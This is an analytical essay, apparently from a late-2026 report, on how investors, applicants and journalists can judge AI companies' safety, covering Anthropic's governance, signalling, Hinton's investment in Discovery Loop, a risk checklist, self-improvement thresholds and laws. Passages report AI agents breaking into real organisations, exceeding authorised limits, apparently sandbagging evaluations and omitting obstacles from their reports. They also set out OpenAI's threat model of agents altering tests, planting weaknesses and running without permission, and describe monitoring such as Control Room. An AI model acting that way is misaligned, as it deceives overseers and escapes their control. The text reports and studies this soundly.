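The founders' special share expires once enough of them leave, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. But he thinks this will happen well after Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world, which would be too late for the decisions that worry safety-minded investors most.

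### What the law adds

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors more freedom to be careful. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other interests against the price. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit is costly.

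Being allowed to be careful doesn't oblige a company to be careful, though, and the law gives outsiders little help in enforcing such a duty. Delaware lets shareholders sue directors who fail to balance profit against the public purpose, but only shareholders who own at least 2% of the company. Once the company is listed, the threshold is 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. At the offer price, 2% of Anthropic's outstanding shares cost about $22 billion, so the listing gave the right to sue to many early investors whose stakes had been far too small. They would probably lose, because the law protects any disinterested and informed decision that a sensible person could have made, but suing might force the company to disclose how it made its decision.

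People without shares can't use that rule, so they have to find other grounds. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm.

### Promises that cost something

Defenders of Anthropic can point to times when it gave up money or an advantage. It finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In February 2026, the same week it dropped its pledge to pause, it refused to let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then sanctioned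 the company under two supply-chain laws. In April, Anthropic gave a new model, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking.

In these cases the company's leaders made the decisions. They are safety-minded owners themselves, so this is some evidence for funding founders who share one's fears. But the founders were free to decide otherwise, and nothing in these cases suggests that outside investors restrained them.

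The training pauses of 2026 are weaker evidence about the effect of ownership. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, and in August it said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its own agents' break-in that month. In September, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, it shelved the release of a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI did this even though three of the directors who challenged its chief executive had lost their seats. Since both companies slowed down after similar incidents, embarrassment and the fear of another accident probably explain the pauses better than Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does.

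A listed company may find the next delay harder. Legal experts told NPR that pressure over the share price could cloud decisions such as whether to hold back a risky model. Amodei tried to address this concern on the day of the listing. In a message quoted by Hindustan Times, he promised to pace AI training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that it is safe, and not to give in to business or political pressure.

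Amodei has promised that Anthropic will wait if it has doubts about its next model, even if a competitor is ahead. The company's written policy from February would let it continue in that case, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Outside shareholders couldn't hold Amodei to his promise. The three directors whom the trust chooses on its own could try, but they would need a fourth vote.

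## What a mission statement and well-known backers tell outsiders

Most people who have to decide whether to trust an AI company own no shares in it and can't examine its models. Job applicants, customers, journalists and legislators mainly see the company's stated mission and the names of its investors.

In *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), the sociologist Mark Suchman described legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation's actions are desirable or proper by its society's standards. He distinguished three types. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest, as when a hospital welcomes a startup that might find it new drugs. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that the activity is right, based on the organisation's results, procedures, structure and leaders. Cognitive legitimacy means that people take the activity for granted, as they do banking.

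Outsiders have few results by which to judge a capability startup and can't see its procedures, so they have to rely on its structure, such as public benefit status, and the people associated with it. Suchman thought that legitimacy based on particular people tends not to last. He also pointed out that an organisation can depart far from society's norms and stay legitimate because nobody notices. A startup that looks proper to outsiders can therefore still be dangerous.

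### What a backer's name does for a young company

In *Interorganizational Endorsements and the Performance of Entrepreneurial Ventures* (1999), Toby Stuart, Ha Hoang and Ralph Hybels followed about 300 young American biotechnology firms backed by venture capital. Firms with prominent shareholders and business partners went public sooner and at higher valuations, and the difference was largest among young firms whose prospects were most uncertain. One explanation is that a prominent partner has a reputation to lose and chooses carefully, so other people treat its choice as a sign of the firm's quality. Prominent partners may also pick better firms to begin with, a possibility the study couldn't rule out even after allowing for measurable differences such as patents.

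Founders will accept a lower valuation to be associated with a well-known investor. David Hsu's *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?* (2004) compared different investors' offers to the same company, using 51 startups that had received several offers in their first professional funding round. Founders were three times as likely to accept an offer from a highly reputable investor, and those investors got their shares at a discount of 10% to 14%. If an ordinary fund valued a startup at $10 million before investing $2 million, it would get 16.7% of the company. A famous fund investing the same amount at a valuation 12% lower would get 18.5%. Tallinn's guess that Anthropic might have got a better price without him and Moskovitz fits this pattern, although he thought the founders wanted freedom from the profit motive more than they wanted his reputation.

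Evidence from randomised experiments is more mixed. *Attracting Early-Stage Investors* (2017), by Shai Bernstein, Arthur Korteweg and Kevin Laws, reports an experiment in which about 4,500 investors received emails with varying information about 21 startups on the fundraising site AngelList. The investors responded strongly to information about the founders but not, on average, to the names of existing lead investors. *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?* (2022), by Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues, however, reports that when AngelList randomly told some job seekers that a startup had a top-tier investor, the same startup attracted significantly more interest, especially if it was at an early stage.

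This finding supports part of Remmelt Ellen's case against funding Anthropic, because he thinks the safety community's approval helped the company recruit. But the experiment tested investors whose names suggest that a startup will succeed. Someone choosing an employer for its caution might react differently to Tallinn's name than an ordinary job seeker does to a famous fund's.

Other startups benefited from Jeff Dean's name in the same way before he founded Discovery Loop. In Fortune (2025), Dylan Reid of Zetta Venture Partners, which had invested alongside Dean in three companies, said that having Dean as a shareholder helped "for sure". Reid took it as a sign that an expert had examined the technology and found it interesting, but that interest isn't evidence that the technology is safe.

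Public trust in AI companies is low. Gallup and Bentley University found in 2025 that 31% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, up from 21% two years earlier. When Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018, about half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, and Facebook came last among the organisations listed. So people distinguish between developers, but neither survey tested whether safety-minded investors make people trust an AI company more, and the idea that they do remains a guess.

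### Cheap and costly signals

Economists call something a signal if it helps outsiders tell apart companies that they can't inspect. It works only if the companies that lack the quality find it harder or more expensive to send. Suppose that 30% of AI startups are careful, and that 90% of careful startups and 80% of careless ones say that safety is their mission. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a startup with such a mission is careful:

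(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 ÷ 0.83, or about 33%

A mission statement barely changes the estimated chance that a startup is careful, because careless companies can make one almost as easily as careful ones. Suppose that 30% of careful startups and only 3% of careless ones accept a binding veto by an outside body. If a startup initially has a 30% chance of being careful, accepting the veto raises that chance to about 81%. Acceptance is informative because a careless company expects to lose money when the outside body uses the veto.

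| What outsiders look for | Careful startups that have it | Careless startups that have it | Chance of being careful if present | Chance of being careful if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety mission | 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% |
| Famous backer who fears AI | 20% | 10% | 46% | 28% |
| Binding outside veto | 30% | 3% | 81% | 24% |

All of these percentages are invented, and the row for a famous backer is based on the generous assumption that such people are twice as likely to invest in a careful company as in a careless one. More generally, when nearly every company states a safety mission, its absence is more informative than its presence. And when most careful startups don't accept a veto either, as in the example, refusing one is only weak evidence of carelessness.

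Accepting a veto becomes weaker evidence that a startup is careful if careless companies learn that they can accept one and weaken it later, because more of them will then accept. If 15% of careless companies did, accepting a veto would raise the chance that a startup is careful only to about 46%. Outsiders should therefore care about who can change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as about what the trust can do.

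Adding up several signals can mislead outsiders too. A company may adopt a safety mission, choose public benefit status and invite a worried scientist to invest, all to improve its public image. An outsider who treated these as three independent pieces of evidence would think the company much more careful than it is.

### A safety mission or candour about speed

When Mechanize launched, some effective altruists feared that, as with Anthropic, people from their circles had started a company that would end up making AI more capable. An Anthropic employee replied that the companies differed because Anthropic's founders had set out to make AI go well, while Mechanize made hardly any claim to altruistic motives. Mechanize's founders do believe that full automation would benefit billions of people, but they never presented the company as a way to make AI safer.

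Mechanize's candour about its plan helps outsiders. People who feared rapid automation were unlikely to join, invest or donate by mistake, and critics could object on the first day. When a company states a safety mission, outsiders can take years to find out whether the mission restrains it.

However, a stated mission gives critics and employees a standard to hold a company to. When Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause training, it had to explain why publicly, and an employee could keep a list of breaches that would justify resigning. Mechanize can't be held to account in this way because it never promised to go slowly. The political theorist Jon Elster wrote of the "civilizing force of hypocrisy", meaning that people who claim good motives in public often have to behave somewhat better to keep the claim believable.

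The extra recruits and goodwill that a safety mission brings are good only if the company deserves them. If a careless company with this help does as much harm as a careful one does good, safety missions do good on average only when more than half of the companies that state them are careful. In the example above, only a third are. If a careless company could cause a catastrophe, the share of careful companies would have to be much higher.

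So being candid about speed is a less troubling way to treat people, but the plan it reveals may be more troubling than an average company's. In the example, a startup with no safety mission has only an 18% chance of being careful. Frankness is a reason to believe a company, but estimates of the danger should rest on what it builds, because candour doesn't make training environments less useful to a laboratory that wants to automate its research.

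Jeff Clune of Recursive Superintelligence works on self-improving AI while admitting that it is dangerous. He says he respects people who refuse to do this work, but wants the most talented researchers, especially those who care about safety, to take part. He also argues that the same open-ended methods can make AI safer by automatically finding surprising abilities and failures. His frankness gives potential recruits a fairer picture than a purely optimistic pitch would. But like a mission statement, it requires little sacrifice, and it could attract the people whose presence reassures everyone else.

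### Hinton's name on Discovery Loop

Discovery Loop describes its purpose in broad terms that almost any AI company could use. It says on its website that it wants to build AI that acts as "a deeply positive, empowering force for humanity", and on its careers page, quoted by Mint, it describes such AI as a partner in solving important problems.

Public benefit status is a little more informative, but companies can give it up. Elon Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation and had dropped the status by May 2024, but the public didn't learn this until CNBC reported it in 2025. According to newmoney's *Discovery Loop*, a Greek summary of a Financial Times report, Dean's company also plans to give away some of its innovations. Doing so could cost it revenue, so the plan is better evidence of public spirit than a slogan is. The plan isn't clearly evidence of caution, because free methods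 for automating AI research could help others develop AI faster.

Geoffrey Hinton's investment attracts more attention than any of this. Stanciuc (2026) named him and Yann LeCun directly under the headline of *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*. A reader who knows Hinton as the scientist who left Google to warn about AI could easily conclude that he had looked at the company and found it safe.

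Hinton's statements in the months before the announcement make this puzzling. In September 2026 he and more than 20 other researchers published a paper on the automation of AI research, the field where Discovery Loop is starting. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they warned such automation could set off an "intelligence explosion" that squeezes years of progress into months or less. They thought it could bring medical cures forward by years, but also that people could lose control of AI, which at the extreme might mean human extinction.

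Hinton repeated the warning in October, when he defended his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades in a Guardian interview relayed by *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). He said that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The day the interview appeared, he and about 400 scientists signed a letter calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. Fakti.bg's *Geoffrey Hinton* reports that he also objected to letting the technology industry write its own safety rules, comparing it to letting tobacco and asbestos companies draft the warnings about their products. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI* reported the same month that he believed Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understand the risks but prefer the money.

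*‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) appeared on 20 November, 12 days before Dean announced the round. It described Hinton as firmly in favour of slowing AI down. Hinton thought AI was close to developing its own successors without human help. He was glad that Anthropic warned about the dangers, but wasn't persuaded by its argument for pressing ahead in case China gets there first. He asked whether someone in his position should join a company that worries more about safety than its rivals, or "just try and slow everything down anyway".

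By early December Hinton had apparently given no public reason for investing in Discovery Loop. Dean named him among the individual investors he admired, but didn't quote him or say how much he had invested. Dean also didn't say when each investor had committed, so Hinton may have decided to invest before he gave some of these interviews.

Hinton was more forthcoming in 2024, when he joined the advisory board of the materials startup CuspAI. Bloomberg's *AI Legend Geoffrey Hinton to Advise UK Green Materials Startup* (2024) described him as selective about whom he had advised since leaving Google. In a statement quoted in Cronicaweb's *El ‘Padrino de la IA’ sale de las sombras*, he said that AI would cause some of humanity's problems and solve others, and that CuspAI's work against climate change had impressed him. Outsiders could compare that reason with what the company did, but they have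 nothing similar for Discovery Loop.

Hinton's backing of Discovery Loop could be consistent with his warnings for several reasons. In an interview summarised by Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he said that AI won't stop and that it is too valuable in science, medicine and education for people to refuse to use it because of the risk. He wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release, as drug companies must. A shareholder in a drug company can support drug regulation without contradiction, and Hinton may see his backing of Discovery Loop the same way. He may also plan to give any profits to safety work, as Tallinn does, though he hasn't said so.

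Personal ties may better explain Hinton's investment. He worked with the founders at Google, and in 2015 he, Dean and Oriol Vinyals wrote an influential paper on training small models to imitate large ones. In 2023 Radical Ventures described him as an investor in the firm. Jordan Jacobs, who runs Radical and co-founded a research institute with Hinton, led its investment in Discovery Loop and is joining the board. Hinton might have invested because he trusts these people, without studying the company's safety plans. Radical is willing to fund self-improving AI. In *The Race for Recursive Self-Improvement*, Rosenberg announced its investment in another laboratory, Inherent, whose mission is AI that improves itself to discover new knowledge.

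The length of the investor list also weakens the signal. If only 2% of investors in such rounds shared Hinton's fears, and they invested independently of one another, a list of 200 would still include at least one of them about 98% of the time. The company also chooses which names to mention. LeCun is on the same list, and he and Hinton disagree completely about the danger, so their shared reason for investing is probably respect for the founders or an expectation of profit.

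Hinton has no announced role at Discovery Loop, whereas newmoney reports that Vinod Khosla will attend board meetings as an observer. Outsiders therefore have good reason to treat Hinton's investment as evidence that the science is promising, but very little reason to treat it as evidence that the company is careful. Their view of the company's carefulness could change a lot if Hinton said what he asked the founders about safety and how they answered.

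### When ties to safety funders cost standing

A backer who worries about AI safety can also make people trust a company less. Critics of AI safety often accuse its funders of attempting regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was harming startups. Dario Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that a California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

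The exemption is good evidence that Anthropic wasn't using the law to crush small rivals. It also means that a startup working on self-improving AI, with billions in funding and almost no sales, could escape the law's heaviest duties. But no reply could settle what Anthropic's motives were, because a company that sincerely fears AI might support many of the same rules as one that wants to burden its competitors. Safety groups have the same problem when their donors own Anthropic shares. Even if their advice is honest, legislators may discount it, and Anthropic's rivals have an incentive to mention the shares.

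Anthropic has kept its distance from effective altruism, which suffered badly from its links with Sam Bankman-Fried and, fairly or not, with the attempt to fire Sam Altman. In 2025 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told Wired that she was no expert on effective altruism, didn't identify with the terminology and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said that she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism wasn't a theme of the organisation.

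Effective altruists quickly listed the connections:

- Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign a public pledge, popular in the movement, to give away a tenth of one's income, and Askell was the 67th.
- Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded two of the movement's best-known organisations and had joined Anthropic that January.
- The trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors then included the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism.
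- Three of the movement's largest funders had invested early.

Critics said Anthropic was being evasive about facts anyone could check, and that this made them less willing to trust it when more was at stake. Some added that the company had drawn money and staff from the movement and owed it some public credit.

Another Anthropic employee thought the quotes gave a misleading picture of the company, but was reluctant to blame the people quoted. The employee said that many colleagues were effective altruists, and that Anthropic was much closer to the movement than almost any other large company, though much less close than the movement's own organisations. The employee added that some of Anthropic's fiercest opponents are also effective altruists, and that it is hard for people to come across well when a journalist is looking for their most awkward remarks. Others thought it unfair that critics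 had quoted the couple's wedding website, which praised effective altruism.

Daniela Amodei's statement that she doesn't identify with the label may be true, and she is free to change her mind. Her claim not to be an expert is harder to accept because she is so close to the movement's leaders, and the charge that she wasn't candid seems fair on that point. She could have said that the movement influenced many of Anthropic's people but that the company doesn't belong to it. This matters much less than how Anthropic tests its models. But outsiders have to take much of that testing on trust, so they are right to notice when the company's leaders play down something easy to verify.

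Epoch AI lost standing for the opposite reason: people worried about AI came to think it was too close to AI companies. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI had paid for the work, but Epoch didn't disclose this until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Carina Hong, a mathematics student at Stanford, said six major contributors had told her they hadn't known OpenAI would have special access, and that most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

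Replying for Epoch, Tamay Besiroglu said the organization had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and could see the solutions to all but a held-out set. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they took part.

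In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of the public version of o3 and got a score of about 10%. OpenAI had probably used a more powerful version and more computing power, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's earlier score was false. But Epoch published a result that was awkward for OpenAI, which had funded Epoch, and that is better evidence of Epoch's independence than its apology.

The same month, Besiroglu and two colleagues announced Mechanize. People who had accepted his apology for the benchmark learned that he wanted to automate all work as fast as possible. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, did little to reassure them with his remarks about his own older relatives.

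None of this makes Epoch's published research wrong. Anyone can check its data on training runs and chips, whatever its staff hope AI will do, but outsiders can't check a private agreement between Epoch and a laboratory. After FrontierMath, they have good reason to ask about such agreements before relying on a new benchmark.

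## How to assess a company's risk profile

A company's risk profile consists of the ways it could add to serious harm, how likely each one is, and what limits it. An investor, a job applicant or a journalist can learn a lot about it from nine questions, none of which depends on who else has invested. If a company gives an answer listed in the last column of the table, the investor shouldn't sign, the applicant shouldn't accept, and the journalist shouldn't call the company careful until it fixes the problem.

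| Subject | Question | Evidence that would answer it | Finding that should stop the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Which part of AI research would the work take over from people? | Technical papers, a breakdown of what the agents change | The company won't say what its AI is meant to do unsupervised |
| Distance from the frontier | How do its computing power and results compare with the largest laboratories'? | Cloud contracts, size of training runs, tests that outsiders ran | It is near the frontier and has no rule for stopping |
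| Recipients | Who gets the method, and what may they do with it? | Customer list, licences, agreements with shareholders | It sells automated AI research to buyers it doesn't vet |
| Threshold and halt | Which measured result would make the company stop, and what would it stop? | A published rule that names the test and the person who decides | No rule, or a rule that leads only to another review |
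| Outside testing | Who has tested the systems, with what access, and who controls the report? | The testers' report and contract | The company cites a test that the testers won't confirm |
| Internal agents | What can the company's own AI agents read and change, and who can stop them? | Access rules, incident records, a drill in which staff stop every agent | Agents can alter the training or testing of the next model without review |
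| Power over the chief executive | Who can delay a training run or release that the chief executive wants? | Charter, share classes, list of directors | Nobody, or only people the chief executive can remove |
| Sale or listing | Which promises would bind a new owner? | Charter, licence terms, investors' agreement | The safety promises end when the company is sold |
| Record | Which dated promises has the company kept? | Old versions of its policies, compared with what it did | It dropped a costly promise without telling anyone |

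People in different positions can get different answers. Someone investing in an oversubscribed round can't easily insist on anything, but may see documents that the public can't. An engineer the company badly wants to hire probably has more leverage and can ask several future colleagues the same question. A journalist can report that a company refused to answer.

### What makes an answer useful

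A funder should care a lot about whether a company is building AI that schedules jobs on a cluster, which saves money, or AI that decides which experiments are worth running, which would remove a main reason why people still set the pace of research. An outside test such as RSI Arena could help. According to a secondary source, therandomarchivist's *2027*, researchers published it in October 2026. They gave ten AI agents a basic language model and a budget for experiments, and all ten turned the model into a working assistant. GPT-6 Astra did best, closing a median 76% of the gap between the basic model and a reference assistant. A startup could put its own agents through the same test and publish the score.

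A safety threshold works best when two people who see the same results would agree on whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI's top level for cybersecurity, "Critical", comes fairly close to this standard. *Path to Astra* gives two ways for a model to reach it. One is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help. That definition specifies the act, the targets and the amount of help, though people could still argue about how many systems count as "many".

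Checking what the company does once a model crosses a risk threshold is just as important. OpenAI rated both of its GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity in November 2026. It responded by setting stricter limits on requests for hacking help, but still released the models in ChatGPT (Infobae, *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad*, 2026). An investor who knew only that the company had a "Critical" threshold might have expected it to stop the release.

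One outside test is rarely enough. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post in his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed OpenAI's report on those models. OpenAI's own tests found very little progress in biology since GPT-6 Astra, but Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. He can't prove this, but OpenAI reported more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being evaluated. A company's supervisors therefore need both test scores and records of how its models behave in ordinary work.

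Those supervisors should probably look for the problems OpenAI describes in its analysis of internal research agents, which thezvi quotes. OpenAI warns that an agent could alter test results, plant weaknesses in research software or mislead researchers about an experiment, in ways that could pass for ordinary work. An agent might also obtain passwords or a copy of a model and run without permission. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Staff who read only an agent's summary of its work would probably miss some of these problems.

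Checking has to grow with the number of agents. Suppose that one automated change in 1,000 is harmful and that reviewers catch 90% of the harmful ones. Of 5,000 changes, five would be harmful, with about a 41% chance that at least one got through. Of 500,000 changes, 500 would be harmful and about 50 would get through. To keep the chance of missing any at about 40%, reviewers would have to catch 99.9% of the harmful ones while reviewing a hundred times as many changes.

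Before OpenAI expanded its own use of GPT-6.2 Astra, it improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the company's protections into containment during research, close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse after release. A small startup may not need anything as elaborate as Control Room, but it could still show an investor how it provides each of these protections and how long it takes to stop every agent.

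A company could also publish its ratio of agent work to human work, which would give outsiders an idea of how much there is to supervise. By August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of agent time for every day of human work, according to therandomarchivist.

Anyone checking a company's record needs dated copies of what it published. thezvi reports that on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6.2, it edited a passage to describe self-improvement as something that might happen one day rather than something that was coming. A small edit like this is easy to miss, as is a company's decision to give up public benefit status.

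### Ratings of the large developers

The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year. A panel of independent experts grades companies in six areas, giving a score on the US GPA scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F 0. The July 2026 edition used 37 indicators, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. xAI fell from fourth in the previous edition to seventh, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Ranks can change this much between editions, so anyone who quotes one should give its date.

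The index is most useful for comparing what large companies have done about safety in general. As eWeek points out, its scores don't certify that any particular model is safe. They also combine harms that AI already causes with preparations for extreme failures, so someone who cares only about self-improvement should look at the separate grades. The Future of Life Institute isn't neutral about AI. Its chair, Max Tegmark, responded to the July results by saying that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Accelerationists would reject that description, but they could still use the index to look up a company's safeguards.

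According to Axios, the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four highest-ranked companies in the index, had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous. This suggests that investors should heavily discount a startup's promise to pause. It doesn't mean that these four are more dangerous than companies that never promised to pause, since those companies had no promise to break.

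At AI Lab Watch, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman chose his own criteria for how well companies were preparing for extreme risks and weighted each by how important he thought it was. He published the weights, so readers could see where they disagreed with him. A scorecard that depends on one person's judgement is easier to understand than a panel's average, but it may be harder to keep up to date.

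Neither rating helps much with startups. The institute's nine companies are Anthropic, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai, and Stein-Perlman also concentrated on large developers. An investor in Recursive Superintelligence or Discovery Loop can use the questions behind these ratings but won't find either company rated.

### Thresholds for self-improvement

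The three highest-ranked developers have all written thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The table gives versions from 2025 because they are specific enough to compare. Anthropic has since replaced its version.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": as helpful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | "Critical": fully automated AI research, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
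| Anthropic, 2025 | AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | AI brings about two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Use of AI makes AI progress substantially faster than it was historically | AI can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and that one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

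Several outlets correctly reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI model had reached the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November and quoted by thezvi, found that GPT-6.2 Astra met the threshold but the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol did not. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives the same ratings. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, no model in the earlier GPT-5.6 family had reached High.

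OpenAI based the rating on five kinds of task:

- finding out why one of its own research experiments had failed, from the code and logs
- writing a small program that does a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip
- cutting the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy
- improving a trained model at a given task within a fixed budget
- building machine-learning models for data competitions

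therandomarchivist reports that Astra cut the small language model's training time by an average of 42.87% and Sol by 14.59%. That is a large difference between two models released on the same day. But these were short experiments on a single type of chip, and a trick that speeds up a small model may not work on a large one. Mowshowitz thinks the tests give a limited picture unless OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model.

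OpenAI called Astra the first model at this level that it had released externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached that level earlier. Unreleased models matter because a research agent can speed up or corrupt AI development before any customer has used it. A startup that uses its own product first could make a lot of progress without releasing anything, so its threshold needs to cover internal use from the start.

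The companies' thresholds also differ in how large a speed-up they allow. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, and attributed this mostly to AI. That is roughly the higher threshold Anthropic set in 2025, but far below the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind now says only "substantially", though an earlier version gave a doubling as an example. METR's estimate suggests that a company could be near the limit under its own rule and far from it under a competitor's. It doesn't prove that Anthropic crossed its old threshold, because the three companies measure from different starting dates.

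Anthropic's newer wording covers AI that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams in fields including AI. The company considered this plausible as soon as early 2027, according to a post by therandomarchivist. The same post quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who said in October 2026 that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Google itself judges whether that counts as substantial acceleration under Google DeepMind's rule.

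Each company wrote its thresholds for itself, so none of them binds a startup. A startup would also struggle to copy the ones based on pace, because a company founded in August has no historical rate to compare with. It could use its own logs instead. For instance, it could promise to stop its automated loops if two doublings of software efficiency in a row, on the same chips, each took less time than the one before, and to restart them only after people outside the team had reviewed the cause. Discovery Loop says it controls when and where all its experiments run, so it probably already has most of the data it would need.

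### Which laws reach a company with no revenue

Legislators have mostly targeted companies that train very large models and have high revenue. A startup can have a billion dollars in the bank and still fall below the revenue threshold, because money from investors isn't revenue.

| Law | Size of training run | Revenue test | Effect on a startup with no revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in the previous year, for the heaviest duties | Above the training line, it must report serious safety incidents, publish basic facts about a new model and protect whistleblowers, but it needn't publish a safety framework |
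| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million, for the main duties | It escapes the main duties |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | None | It has the full duties if it offers such a model in the EU |

Suppose a chip does 400 trillion useful operations (single steps of arithmetic) a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the American threshold, would then cost about $140 million, and one of 10²⁵ about $14 million. Recursive's contract with Amazon's cloud business, worth about $410 million, could pay for nearly three runs at the American threshold. So Recursive can probably afford to cross that threshold, but it would avoid California's heaviest duties until its sales passed $500 million a year.

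The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered startups better than the final law does. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, so Recursive could have been covered after using a quarter of its Amazon contract. The final law follows California's and bases its threshold on revenue instead.

A sale can bring a startup under these rules because California adds a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it or are under the same control. If Google bought a startup outright, Google's revenue would count. Alphabet's stake in Discovery Loop probably doesn't make Alphabet's revenue count, unless the stake is much larger than an ordinary seed investment. Hiring a startup's staff wouldn't make the new employer's revenue count either, although the staff would then work for a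 company that the law covers.

The EU AI Act has no revenue test, but its duties depend on a company offering a model on the European market. They include assessing and reducing serious risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. Research before a model reaches the market is largely outside the Act. A company that used its AI only to improve its own AI could therefore run thousands of rounds of this with few duties in Europe.

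All three laws also focus on the computing used to train a single model. Ten thousand experiments of 10²² operations together use as much computing as one run at the American threshold, but each is far below it. California counts the computing used for later changes to a model towards its total, so a company that kept improving the same model might eventually cross the threshold. But a company that kept discarding its experiments and starting again might stay below it, even if it had learned how to build something dangerous.

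Because Mechanize trained no models, these rules would reach its customers instead.

A court could act sooner than a legislature. According to EconoTimes, Californian nonprofits asked a court in November 2026 to stop five groups of developers from building more capable systems, and to bar AI from conducting or directing research into such systems. If the nonprofits won, the order would normally bind only the developers they sued.

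### Three startups compared

The next table applies the nine questions to Recursive Superintelligence, Mechanize and Discovery Loop. "Shown" means a public record or an outsider's check supports the answer. "Claimed" means the company, a backer or a press report has stated it. "Not found" means the answer isn't in the founder's statement named in the cell, though the company may have given it elsewhere. "Open" means someone still needs to ask the company.

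| Subject | Recursive Superintelligence | Mechanize | Discovery Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
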